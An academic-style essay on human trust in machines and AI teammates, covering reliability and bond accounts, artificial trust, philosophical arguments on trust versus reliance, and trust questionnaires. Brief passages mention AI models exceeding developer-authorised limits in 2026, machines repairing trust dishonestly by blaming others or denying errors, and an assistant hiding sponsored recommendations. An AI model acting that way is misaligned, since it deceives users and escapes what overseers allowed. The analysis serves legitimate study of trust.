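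However, the Beta model also predicts that a failure matters less after a long good history, so this effect is not by itself evidence of goodwill. After 180 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, another failure would lower the pilot's estimate by only 0.004, compared with 0.038 after 18 and 2. Unlike the Beta model, relationship equity also counts acts unrelated to performance. If the aircraft had thanked the pilot after each flight, the bond account predicts that she would forgive the third failure more easily, even though her estimate of its reliability should be the same.

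The aircraft's behavior can affect how much a failure damages the pilot's trust. De Visser and colleagues distinguish failures that the machine predicts from those it does not. If the aircraft predicts that it will perform poorly under trees, it can warn the pilot beforehand and refer back to the warning if it misses something. If it did not predict the failure, it has to repair trust afterwards, for instance with an apology or an explanation. However, needless warnings make a machine seem less capable than it is.

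Some of the repair methods that de Visser and colleagues list are dishonest, such as blaming someone else or "gas-lighting", which here means insisting that no error occurred. A machine might therefore keep a person's goodwill without improving its performance. De Visser and colleagues propose, for others to test, that equity grows when people trust each other about as much as they should and shrinks when they do not. If so, a machine that misled its partner would eventually lose equity.

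They also expect partners with little equity to rely more on formal agreements, which specify who owes what to whom and under which condition. After the third failure, a pilot with little goodwill left might require the aircraft to make a second pass over any valley more than half covered by trees. A pilot with plenty of goodwill might not bother. But the second pass would find more vehicles regardless of how the pilot felt about the aircraft, so in this case goodwill could lead her to skip a useful precaution.

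The pilot cannot yet use the theory to decide what to do. She can compare her estimate of 0.826 with a threshold, but she has nothing to compare 15 points of equity with. De Visser and colleagues say that their model is not ready to run on a computer, and they deliberately left open how to measure trust.

### When goals differ

John Lee, of Lee and See, later developed a more relational model of trust with Erin Chiou. The model describes how trust between a person and a machine develops over repeated interactions, without assuming that they always have the same goals. The National Academies adopted this model in their review of research on AI teammates.

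Chiou and Lee distinguish coordination from cooperation. In coordination, team members share a goal and have to fit their actions together. For example, the pilot and the aircraft may need to enter a valley from the same end, though either end would do. The pilot only has to predict which end the aircraft will take. In cooperation, each member has its own goals and may have to give something up for the team.

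Chiou and Lee describe such situations with a table of choices and outcomes. Suppose the pilot and the aircraft have separate tasks, and each can help with the other's. The one that helps loses 3 points, and the other gains 10. The aircraft's points stand for progress on the tasks its operators gave it.

| | Aircraft helps | Aircraft keeps to its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot helps | 7 points each | Pilot loses 3, aircraft gains 10 |
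| Pilot keeps to her own task | Pilot gains 10, aircraft loses 3 | 0 points each |

The pilot and the aircraft each score 3 points more by not helping, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if neither does. Suppose the pilot has to decide first whether to help, and the aircraft may help in return only if she helps. Helping is worthwhile for her if the chance of getting help back is above 30%. In a case like this, her trust directly affects the outcome. In coordination, according to Chiou and Lee, the benefits of trust are more interpersonal and build up over time, much like the benefits of being on good terms with colleagues.

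A machine's goals can differ from its human partner's even if nobody intended them to. The National Academies' committee notes that an AI system may act on more information than its human teammate has. The aircraft might turn away from the pilot's valley because another unit needs it more urgently. The pilot could come to distrust it even though it has performed well, and more correct reports about vehicles would not reassure her. The committee thinks it would help if the person and the machine could influence each other's actions, and if the machine adapted to the person and the situation. Chiou and Lee call this adaptation responsivity.

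The relational model falls between the accounts of trust as a social bond and trust as an estimate of reliability. The pilot can still estimate the probability that the aircraft will return her help, without feeling any affection for it. But she needs to estimate how likely it is to help when helping requires a sacrifice, and she can learn little about that from searches in which the aircraft sacrificed nothing. She would learn more from a strain test, in which helping her does require a sacrifice.

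### Evidence of ties to machines

Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon tested in 1996 whether people would treat a computer as a teammate. They told some of their 56 participants that they were interdependent with the computer, and gave some a shared team identity with it. Participants who believed they were interdependent with the computer felt that they were on a team with it, saw it as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and friendlier, and followed it more. Shared identity had none of these effects. Interdependence is not evidence of a computer's competence, so believing in it should not have made the information seem better if people were only estimating reliability. The experiment did not show whether these participants would have been more forgiving of a mistake.

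*Trusting Robots in Teams* (You and Robert) looked at trust more directly. Its 54 teams each had two people and two Lego robots, which the people steered by remote control. One robot carried five water bottles halfway along a course, and the other took them the rest of the way. The fastest teams won money. In some teams, the participants first built their own robots from a kit. In others, they chose a team name, wore matching basketball jerseys, and dressed the robots in baby clothes printed with the same university name as the jerseys.

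People who had built their robots trusted them more than people who had not, averaging 2.76 compared with 2.42 on a five-point scale. The names and uniforms raised trust in the human teammate from 3.61 to 3.98 but had no clear effect on trust in the robots, except in teams that had built them. This agrees with the 1996 finding that a shared label alone does not make people feel attached to a machine.

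You and Robert interpret building a robot as a way of identifying with it, so that it becomes part of the builder's sense of self. But people who assemble a robot also learn how it works, which is evidence about process in Lee and See's sense. The finished robots were identical in every team, so building did not produce a better machine, though it may have given the builders better grounds for confidence in it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of identifying with the robot from the effect of knowing how it works.

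Teams that trusted their robots more finished faster, while teams whose human members trusted each other more were more satisfied. You and Robert conclude that trust in robots improves performance. However, they measured that trust after the race, when participants already knew their times, so finishing fast may have led teams to trust their robots more. Only trust in robots had a statistically significant link to performance, but its coefficient (−0.27) was too close to the one for trust in teammates (−0.23) to show that trust in robots mattered more.

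Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots are the best-known case of attachment to robots outside the laboratory. Julie Carpenter interviewed US military bomb-disposal personnel for a 2013 dissertation. Some said they felt angry or sad when a robot was destroyed, though they also described the robots as tools and said these feelings did not affect their work. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) repeats a story from a book, in which a soldier in Iraq ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue his robot. This is a single anecdote, and the soldier may have had reasons besides affection.

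This kind of attachment probably does not come from an estimate of reliability. Ososky and colleagues cite a review in which military and other field robots of the period ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. But attachment to a robot also differs from trust in it. A soldier may grieve for a robot without believing that its camera works or that it would do anything for him. The stories show that people can feel concern for a machine, which is one part of affect-based trust, but not that soldiers expect the machine to be concerned about them.

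People also easily attribute personality to machines. Ososky and colleagues describe a study in which participants watched a robot vacuum cleaner move in different ways, and all but one used emotional words to describe its behaviour. This tendency may help a bond to form, but it is weak evidence of one, because few people would accept a risk based on the emotions they attribute to a vacuum cleaner.

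Language models can thank people, apologise and joke, all of which should build relationship equity, but there is little direct evidence yet on whether people who work with them form a bond as a result. Tielman and colleagues suggest that the kind of trust the work requires depends on the role. Someone who has a language model summarise papers may only need to trust its performance, whereas someone who develops hypotheses with it may need a deeper trust. Tielman and colleagues do not report measurements of what people feel. In their 2026 experiments with AI systems, Biswas and colleagues asked participants only how likely the AI was to be right, so the results cannot show whether a bond formed.

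### Whether robots have what a teammate needs

In 2007, eleven years after the experiment with 56 people, Nass and Victoria Groom took a much more sceptical view. They wrote that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They recommended that designers consider other ways of organising groups of people and robots.

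Ososky and colleagues explain that members of a good team share mental models, or inner pictures of how something works, that cover the equipment, the task, and each other's roles, knowledge and skills. These models let them anticipate one another when they cannot talk. If a pilot suddenly breaks left, a wingman who knows how she flies can guess that she has seen a missile, while a robot with no model of her would only detect that she had changed course. The robot's lack of a self may be a more serious problem for the bond account. A robot with no interests of its own gives up nothing when it helps, so it is hard to see how it could pass a strain test.

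One reply is that people already work well with partners who do not think as they do. Ososky and colleagues point to teams of people and animals, where people learn from experience what the animal can and cannot do. The National Academies also note that such teams manage without shared mental models. This reply answers the first half of the objection well, but it answers the second half less well, since a dog has interests of its own and can care about its handler.

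Another reply is that engineers can build what robots lack. De Visser and colleagues want robots to reason about what a teammate believes about them, so that a robot can notice when someone expects too much of it. Such a robot would have at least part of the mental model that Groom and Nass thought necessary. Nobody has a comparable proposal for giving a robot a self. De Visser and colleagues may not need one, though, because their theory concerns the goodwill a person perceives. Whether a machine can have real goodwill is a separate, philosophical question.

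Groom and Nass also predicted that people would reject robots as teammates, but the evidence is mixed. You and Robert present their results as evidence that people can regard robots as teammates. Their participants worked with the robots willingly enough, but trusted them much less than their randomly assigned human teammate. They rated trust in the robots between about 2.4 and 2.8 and trust in the human between about 3.6 and 4.0.

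### How a machine can trust a person

The bond between colleagues is mutual, and McAllister's affect-based trust depends on each caring about the other. Researchers have therefore asked what it would mean for a machine to trust its human partner. They use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's estimate of how far it can depend on a person.

*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a machine could estimate whether a teammate can do a task and whether the teammate will do it. Willingness depends partly on the task, since people may prefer jobs that are nearby or interesting. The machine would then use both estimates to divide up the work. For example, an aircraft might detect that its pilot checks images more slowly late in a mission and offer to take over.

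The aircraft's decision then affects her trust in it. She may be grateful for the offer, or she may resent the suggestion that she is tired and start to ignore the aircraft's advice. The aircraft might then classify her silence as unwillingness and assign her even fewer tasks. Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose an experiment on a simulated rescue mission to study part of this loop. The machine would ignore people's preferences when dividing up tasks in one condition, use them in another, and in a third use them and also explain the plan before the first mission.

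According to Tielman and colleagues, many people object to artificial trust. Some researchers hold that only humans can trust, and would prefer to speak of a machine's expectations. Others worry that machines will label people untrustworthy or overrule them when they should not. Tielman and colleagues answer the first objection by using "artificial trust" to mean a mechanism inspired by human trust that need not resemble it. In response to the second objection, they suggest that a machine should err on the side of trusting people too much, especially when a decision has moral weight.

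The practical problems may be harder. The machine's estimate of a person's trustworthiness can't be checked, because there is no true value to compare it with. A machine also cannot observe benevolence or integrity in a single action. Tielman and colleagues add that nobody knows how a machine should tell a teammate that it does not trust her, although advocates of transparent machines would presumably want it to tell her.

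Artificial trust consists of estimates that guide decisions, so it is closer to the reliability account than to the bond account. If the aircraft has artificial trust and the pilot feels goodwill, each trusts the other in a different sense. You and Robert suggest that this kind of mismatch may explain why only trust in the human teammate made their participants more satisfied, since a remote-controlled robot, unlike a human, could not return the feeling.

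### From pairs to whole teams

Most research on trust in machines concerns one person and one machine. Larger teams have many more trust relationships. A team of three has six, because each member can trust each of the two others, and a team of five has twenty. Organisational psychologists also study team trust, which Tielman and colleagues describe as a shared belief that members can rely on each other to do their parts and to act honestly and cooperatively.

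An average of individual ratings may not capture a shared belief. If one pilot's trust in the aircraft is 0.9 and her colleague's is 0.3, the average of 0.6 describes neither, and they are likely to disagree about whether to send it. Sangseok You and Lionel Robert averaged their participants' ratings after checking how similar they were within teams. About a quarter of the variation in trust in the robots was between teams, which was enough by the usual standard to justify averaging, but the rest was between people in the same team. It is even less clear how to combine a person's trust with a machine's artificial trust. Tielman and colleagues leave open whether people and machines can share a belief of this kind.

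Trust can also spread through a team. De Visser and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that expressed vulnerability led the people in its group to express more vulnerability to each other. Hostility can spread in the same way, as each person responds to it with hostility. A machine could therefore affect the bonds between its human teammates even if none of them had a bond with the machine.

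Some teams have no time to form bonds. Emergency crews, for example, may start work with people and machines they have never met. They need swift trust, a provisional trust that members of a temporary team grant each other at the outset, based on first impressions and on what they already know about, say, a colleague's profession or a robot's maker. Swift trust is hard to explain as a social bond because it comes before any shared history. On the reliability account, it can be a first estimate based on little evidence.

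Swift trust can still turn into something more personal within minutes. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, had 22 people search a mock building for gas leaks with two wheeled robots. Participants could inspect some pipes alone but had to call a robot for help with others. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. A message on their tablet warned of a possible communications problem, and anyone who then called a robot read that it was unavailable.

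These participants ended the search with less trust in the robots than the others. Their ratings of whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team also fell more. In interviews, some called the robots rude or selfish. One had first assumed there was a signal problem, but began to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. This participant had moved from doubting the robots' ability towards suspecting their motives, which is close to distrust. The suspicion was partly right, because hidden experimenters were steering the robots and ignoring the calls on purpose.

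Most participants nevertheless named capability as the most important part of trust, and only about a quarter chose integrity. Several attributed their initial confidence to the university or the engineers behind the robots, so part of their trust may have been in people. One said that trust was more of a human quality, and that they relied on technology rather than trusting it.

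## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would agree with the participant who relied on technology without trusting it. They separate trust from reliance more sharply than psychologists and engineers usually do, and several have concluded that nobody can trust a machine, however well it works. Their argument has three premises:

1. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, whereas mere reliance leaves a person open only to disappointment.
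2. Only a party with goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have neither goodwill nor commitments.

It follows that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. "Trust" has a narrower meaning here than in Lee and See's definition, under which a pilot trusts her aircraft if she expects it to help her. A supporter of the reliability account could accept the conclusion and call the pilot's estimate something else, as Williamson would have advised. The conclusion is a bigger problem for the bond account because, if the argument is sound, a pilot who trusts her aircraft in the way she trusts her wingman is mistaken about what the aircraft is.

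### A shelf and a colleague

The first premise comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop after they stop trusting it. They may count on security guards to scare off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. But they no longer count on other people's goodwill, and Baier thinks trust differs from reliance because it depends on that goodwill. She also mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

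To test the premise, suppose an office worker loses a day's work because a shelf falls on her laptop. In a second case, the laptop breaks down by itself, and she learns that a colleague lied when he told her he had backed up her files. She loses the same work in both cases, but she has grounds for resentment, and someone to ask for an apology, only in the second. The difference remains even if she loses nothing. If she finds a spare copy of the files, her colleague has still wronged her by lying, whereas a loose shelf that never falls has not wronged her.

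The premise passes this test, but not every failure by a trusted person is a betrayal, because betrayal depends on why the person failed. If the colleague had copied the wrong folder by mistake, he would have disappointed the office worker without betraying her. The pilot's aircraft missing a radar vehicle under trees is more like copying the wrong folder than like lying.

Some accounts of trust leave out betrayal. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) describes a "rational account" that treats trust as a prediction and disregards the other party's motives. Ryan borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, but they are unlikely to say they trust him if they know the reason for it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, gives a different reason to question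 whether all trust is open to betrayal. She describes a basic trust that people have before they can form justified beliefs, and that extends to objects and surroundings as well as people. If she is right, only one kind of trust is open to betrayal, but depending on a colleague would still differ from depending on a shelf.

### Betrayal by a rope

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust but argues that people can feel betrayed by objects too. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and people who have lived through earthquakes speak of the ground betraying them. Nguyen proposes that trusting something to do a job means taking an unquestioning attitude toward whether it will do it. Someone with this attitude tends to accept that the thing will work and to turn away doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can overcome both tendencies.

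Nguyen's own experience shows how this differs from reliance. Another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he depended on other drivers as much as before, and if asked, he would have given the same opinion of their goodwill. But he could no longer drive without worrying about them, and he describes this as losing his trust.

Nguyen argues that people feel betrayed when something fails that has become closely integrated into what they do. People feel betrayed by their own memory when it fails, although memory has no goodwill and makes no promises. A car's steering or a computer mouse can become almost as much a part of someone's activity, so its failure produces a sharper reaction than the collapse of a bookshelf, which he says would only annoy him. A broken commitment is not enough to produce the feeling. Nguyen depends on Apple's manufacturing staff to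 meet their commitment to make working laptops, and he might be furious if they failed, but he would not feel betrayed.

On this view, a pilot who compares 0.864 with 0.85 before every valley relies on her aircraft but does not yet trust it. She will trust it when she stops comparing the numbers and acts on its reports as readily as on what she sees herself. The reliability account leaves this difference out, since two pilots with the same estimate may differ in whether they still think about it.

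However, the shelf is a problem for Nguyen's definition. Most people don't wonder whether a shelf will hold, so they trust it by his definition, yet he says its collapse would not feel like a betrayal. The feeling seems to depend on how closely a thing is tied to a person's activity, which his definition does not mention. He also calls the feeling alienation, which he considers either a type of betrayal or something close to it. He does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. He shows that people can have an attitude towards machines that goes beyond reliance, but not that a machine can wrong anyone as the lying colleague did, so the second premise still holds for that kind of betrayal.

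### What a machine would need

Ryan defends the third premise for AI. He compares three accounts of trust. All three require the trustor to have confidence in the other party, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to what it does, but they differ over motive and betrayal.

| Account | Why the other party acts | Can its failure be a betrayal? | Does AI qualify, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|
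| Rational | Does not matter | No | Yes, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill towards the trustor | Yes | No |
| Normative | Commitment to the relationship with the trustor | Yes | No |

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective test because it feels nothing. Engineers can program a system to act as if it cared about a user, but the outcome does not matter to the system. AI fails the normative test because people cannot hold it responsible, and only a party they can hold responsible can break a commitment. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light when a passenger needs to reach hospital. Tavani writes that he would feel let down by the robot but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, because its programming left it no other choice.

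Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Language models that do many kinds of work fit that description poorly, but his reasons still apply to them, because doing more kinds of work does not show that a system feels anything or can answer for what it does. His premise is about existing machines, though, and future ones could differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, whose work Ryan draws on, as writing in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She may have been thinking of firms and government bodies, which she counted as having wills, but her wording does not rule out a machine with a will of its own.

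Even a sound argument that machines can only be relied on would not show that people never trust them. Ryan calls it misplaced trust when someone thinks a machine could betray them. A pilot who resents her aircraft for missing a vehicle may be making that mistake, but her resentment can still stop her from sending it out again.

### Whose commitment counts

People do not always need goodwill to trust each other, so it may be the wrong thing to look for in a machine. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor just for being professional. In 2014, the philosopher Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. In her view, we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. She includes commitments that are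 unstated or that come with a role.

Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Hawley's example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to depend on the leftovers, but the person has not committed to providing any. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* uses a table to make the same point about distrust. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but nobody distrusts it for that reason.

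Hawley's definition needs a correction. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes Ethel, who is going on holiday and has offers from two reliable friends to water her plants. She turns down Alice and accepts Alistair, because he has had personal problems and getting out of the house would do him good. By Hawley's definition Ethel distrusts Alice, which is plainly false. The paper proposes that not relying on someone counts as distrust only if it comes from doubts about whether they can be relied on. Without this correction, the definition would also count it as distrust when the pilot searches a valley herself because she has no time to assign the task.

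An aircraft has not committed to anything, but its manufacturer may have promised the air force that the aircraft will find nine out of ten vehicles in clear weather. On Hawley's view, the pilot can trust the manufacturer to keep that promise even though it was made to someone else. Similarly, if your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on it, you trust the friend to keep a promise made to your daughter.

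The commitment still belongs to the manufacturer, not the aircraft. The friend who promised the lift will also drive, whereas the manufacturer made the promise and the aircraft does the searching. If the manufacturer tested the aircraft honestly and warned the air force that it performs poorly under trees, and the aircraft then misses a vehicle there, it has failed the pilot, but nobody has betrayed her. If the manufacturer instead hid bad test results and the aircraft happens to find every vehicle, she has lost nothing, but she has the same complaint against the manufacturer as the office worker has against her colleague after finding the spare copy.

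Ryan also argues that trust belongs with people and organisations. In his view, users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company. His practical reason is that calling AI trustworthy could let companies shift responsibility for harm onto their products. If faulty software causes a self-driving car to crash, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car.

Nguyen objects that trust in a manufacturer cannot replace trust in the object. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what this rope has been through, and she cannot learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that some machine-learning systems work in ways their own makers do not understand. Both points are right, but the climber needs to know whether the rope will hold. That is a question about the rope's reliability, and she can consider it separately from the manufacturer's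 honesty.

It is also unclear whether people can trust an organisation in the full sense. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) reports that Hawley herself doubted it, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. Bennett grants that her arguments put the burden of proof on those who disagree, but he thinks an account based on commitments can meet it. Companies make promises and people hold them to those promises, so a manufacturer is at least a better candidate for trust than its aircraft.

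### Trust in a stated contract

Computer scientists have adapted the idea of commitment to machines. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020) define contractual trust as a belief that the trusted party will stick to a specific contract. They hold that all human trust in AI is of this kind, and that anyone discussing it should say what the contract is. A contract might require correct answers, protection of privacy or fair treatment of people.

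In the version of contractual trust that *Trust in AI* (2022) develops, a person writes down what they want from a model, gathers evidence about its behaviour, and arrives at a score for how likely it is to succeed. The model has not agreed to anything, and Tielman and colleagues place the obligation with the developer, which agrees with the conclusion about the aircraft's manufacturer. Despite its name, contractual trust therefore belongs to the reliability account. Like any estimate, it can be wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person's belief that a system will keep a contract may have little to do with how trustworthy the system is.

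Stating which contract an estimate covers is still better than giving a single estimate of reliability, because a machine can keep one contract and break another. The pilot might want her aircraft to report vehicles correctly and to stay inside the area she assigns. After 18 correct reports and 2 wrong ones, her estimate for the first contract is 0.864. If she has never checked where the aircraft flew, her estimate for the second is still the 0.5 she started with. As the aircraft gets better at finding vehicles, she may more easily overlook that she doesn't know whether it stays inside its area.

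Baier saw that people can also fail by doing more than they were asked. She describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may have goodwill, but he has been an untrustworthy babysitter because he took charge of something the parents had not entrusted to him.

In 2026, companies reported that capable AI models had gone beyond what their developers had authorised. Success at a task does not show that a system keeps to its limits, so developers have to test the two separately. An observer who sees only that a system exceeded its limits cannot tell why. Its training may have rewarded finishing the task, its instructions may have been unclear, or it may have been pursuing some other goal.

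### Whether integrity is a kind of reliability

If a person can write "stays within its limits" into a contract and estimate how likely a machine is to comply, integrity might just be reliability over a wider range of situations. The example of the sexist employer seems to support this. His staff have seen his behavior only while sanctions are in force. An estimate of his reliability that also covered situations without sanctions would be much lower, and would express most of what they mean when they say they do not trust him.

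But a wider average is not enough, because integrity is closer to a party's reliability in situations where it could gain by breaking a principle. Suppose one wingman reports truthfully except when the truth would get him into trouble, which happens in 5% of his reports. Another always tries to tell the truth but misremembers 5% of the time, whatever is at stake. Both give true reports 95% of the time. If each accidentally damaged the pilot's aircraft, the first would lie about it, while the second would have a 95% chance of giving a true account.

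The pilot could test her aircraft for this kind of reliability. She would learn little from twenty flights on which it stayed inside its search area if there was nothing outside to attract it. If its training rewarded finding vehicles, she would learn more by placing a few just beyond the boundary. The test resembles the strain tests psychologists use with couples, except that the aircraft does not have to sacrifice anything or care about her.

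Among people, motives matter even when behaviour is perfectly reliable. If the sanctions were certain to last for ever, the employer's staff could count on fair treatment but would still have no reason to be grateful for it. People feel gratitude or resentment because of why someone acts. If Ryan is right that nothing matters to a machine, it has no motives that could warrant either feeling, and its integrity is just its reliability under temptation.

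### What a soldier needs to know

Testing for integrity works only in situations that someone has thought to test, and war produces many others, some of which the enemy creates on purpose. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, consider what this means for soldiers who fight alongside autonomous weapons. They distinguish trust based on predictability or reliability, which suits any artefact, from trust based on understanding another party's values and reasons.

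Predictability is enough for a simple weapon such as a mine, because a soldier only needs to know where it lies and what sets it off. But in slides on the same subject, Roff and Danks describe weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator, respond to changes in context, and plan beyond an immediate goal. These abilities are useful because nobody can specify in advance what the weapon should do, which also makes its past actions a poor guide to its next one.

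Suppose a soldier is advancing behind such a weapon when a friendly vehicle appears from an unexpected direction. If she were following a human comrade, she could predict that he would hold his fire, even if they had never trained for this, because she knows that he wants to avoid killing his own side and checks when he is unsure. She needs to be able to predict the weapon's behavior in the same way, so she needs to know its goal and what would make it stop.

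This is more than a success rate, but it need not include goodwill. A soldier may understand an enemy commander's values well enough to predict his next move without trusting him. To trust the weapon, she must also find its goals acceptable. If a machine's "values" and "reasons" mean the goals it works towards and the way it chooses between actions, they are close to what Lee and See call purpose and process. The reliability account can therefore include them as evidence about situations that the machine's record does not cover.

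People disagree about whether getting this evidence requires looking inside the machine. According to its subtitle, *Trust in AI* holds that interpretability, the ability to understand how a model works, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the model as a black box is both. A soldier could learn a good deal about a weapon's goals by watching it in exercises, as she does with her comrades. But she can also assume that a comrade is built much as she is and fears much the same things, which she can't assume about a weapon. Two weapons that behave alike in every exercise may behave differently when the friendly vehicle appears.

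A soldier also depends on much besides the weapon. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command from a British defence institute, describes trust in AI as expecting certain behaviour from it, without reference to intentions or morality. But it adds that this trust depends not only on performance and reliability but also on the purpose for which commanders use the system and on how armed forces organise and lead their people. The soldier counts on her commander not to send the weapon where nobody has tested it, and the commander, unlike the weapon, can betray her.

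## How each kind of trust is measured

The measure a researcher chooses can determine whether a soldier appears to trust a weapon or only to rely on it. Counting how often the soldier acts on the weapon's reports can reveal an estimate of its reliability, but hardly a social bond. Soldiers asked to rate the weapon's sincerity will do so even if they had never thought of it as sincere or insincere.

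### Questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 questionnaires on trust in technology, as well as many single questions. The most widely used questionnaire is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They identified one group of words that people connect with trust in machines and another that people connect with distrust, and drew 12 statements from them. Five are negative, for example that the system is deceptive or will do harm. Seven are positive, for example that it is dependable, has integrity or is familiar to the person. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 1 counts as a 7, and average all 12.

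The average can hide the difference between weak trust and distrust. Suppose one pilot gives every negative statement a 1 and every positive statement a 2. She has little confidence in her aircraft but isn't suspicious of it. Another pilot gives every statement a 5 except one positive statement, which he gives a 4. He is fairly confident in the aircraft but suspicious of it. After the negative ratings are reversed, both pilots have 49 points, an average of 4.08.

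McGrath and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that answers to the positive and negative statements formed two separate groups. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends measuring distrust separately because it may operate alongside trust, not only as the opposite end of the same scale. The report suggests that the influence of Jian's questionnaire is part of the reason few researchers do so.

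It is unclear whether the questionnaire measures a social bond or an estimate of reliability. McGrath and colleagues had people read about an AI system and imagine having used it. In one version, an assistant had recommended a phone plan with poor reception. In another, it had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so. Trust averaged 3.38 after the poor recommendation and 5.03 after a good one. It averaged 2.83 after the hidden sponsorship and 5.09 after honest advice. A low score does not show whether someone doubts a system's ability or its honesty. The sponsorship story itself could raise both doubts, because the user also ended up with a needlessly expensive plan.

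McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version, which researchers can use repeatedly during a task. People rate whether they are confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. None of the statements mentions integrity, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that performance matters most to users. But they chose the statements partly for how well each predicted people's intention to use the system, and that criterion favours the reliability account.

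McAllister's questionnaire scores the two kinds of trust separately. People rate 11 statements from 1 to 7 according to how far they agree. Six concern cognition-based trust, for example that a colleague's record gives no reason to doubt his competence. Five concern affect-based trust, for example that the two colleagues can talk freely about problems at work, or that both would feel a loss if one were transferred. To study machines, researchers replace the colleague in these statements with a robot or an AI system.

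The statements about competence still work well after this change, but some of those about affection do not. A pilot who would miss her aircraft, but does not believe it would miss her, cannot accurately answer the statement about a shared loss. If she agrees with it, her one-sided attachment may look like a mutual bond. Asking only about her own feelings would avoid this confusion, but it would leave out the expectation that the other party cares, which is part of affect-based trust. Legood and colleagues also doubt whether McAllister's questions separate the two kinds of trust even between people.

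*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), short for Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, presents a questionnaire designed for robots that researchers can also use for people. People rate a robot on 16 words and phrases in four groups of four. The two performance groups cover whether the robot is reliable (for example, predictable and consistent) and capable (skilled and competent). The two moral trust groups cover whether it is sincere (candid and genuine) and ethical (principled and respectable). Each group has its own score, so a researcher can see when people consider a robot capable but not sincere.

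People can also answer that a word does not fit the robot, and researchers treat that answer as missing. This avoids forcing anyone to rate a machine's sincerity, but it can make the averages misleading. If seven out of ten people say "sincere" does not fit a robot and the other three rate it 6, the average is 6. The robot appears to have earned a good deal of moral trust, although most people thought the question did not apply. Researchers should report the number of "does not fit" answers alongside the average.

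Moral trust in this sense also differs from goodwill, because a robot could be sincere and principled without caring about anyone. The second version of the questionnaire, which has 20 items, adds benevolence to cover goodwill.

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether the four groups respond separately. The 798 participants read about robots whose behaviour improved or worsened on one of the four dimensions, and Ullman and Malle present the results as evidence that the dimensions can be told apart. However, the paper that introduced the 16-item version reports no test of validity, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires about robots. According to the same entry, the paper on the second version reports neither reliability nor validity, and much of the development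 work is in Ullman's dissertation.

Longer questionnaires are not necessarily better at detecting a change in trust. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* used a Covid-19 triage scenario to compare a single question with two questionnaires, including the multidimensional measure, and found all three equally sensitive. Researchers can therefore use a single question to detect a fall in trust after an error, but not to tell whether people lost confidence in the machine's ability or in its honesty.

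It is less clear whether the same questionnaires work in teams. Researchers wrote them to measure trust in people or in automation, so they may miss changes in trust that occur only when the two work as a team. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) evaluates them for this reason. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, conclude that established scales of trust in automation measure two distinct constructs, so a score on one scale cannot stand in for a score on another.

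### Following alerts and advice

Researchers can measure trust without questionnaires by recording what people do with a machine's output. Most of these measures fit the view that trust is an estimate of reliability, because someone who thinks a machine is usually right has a reason to act on its output.

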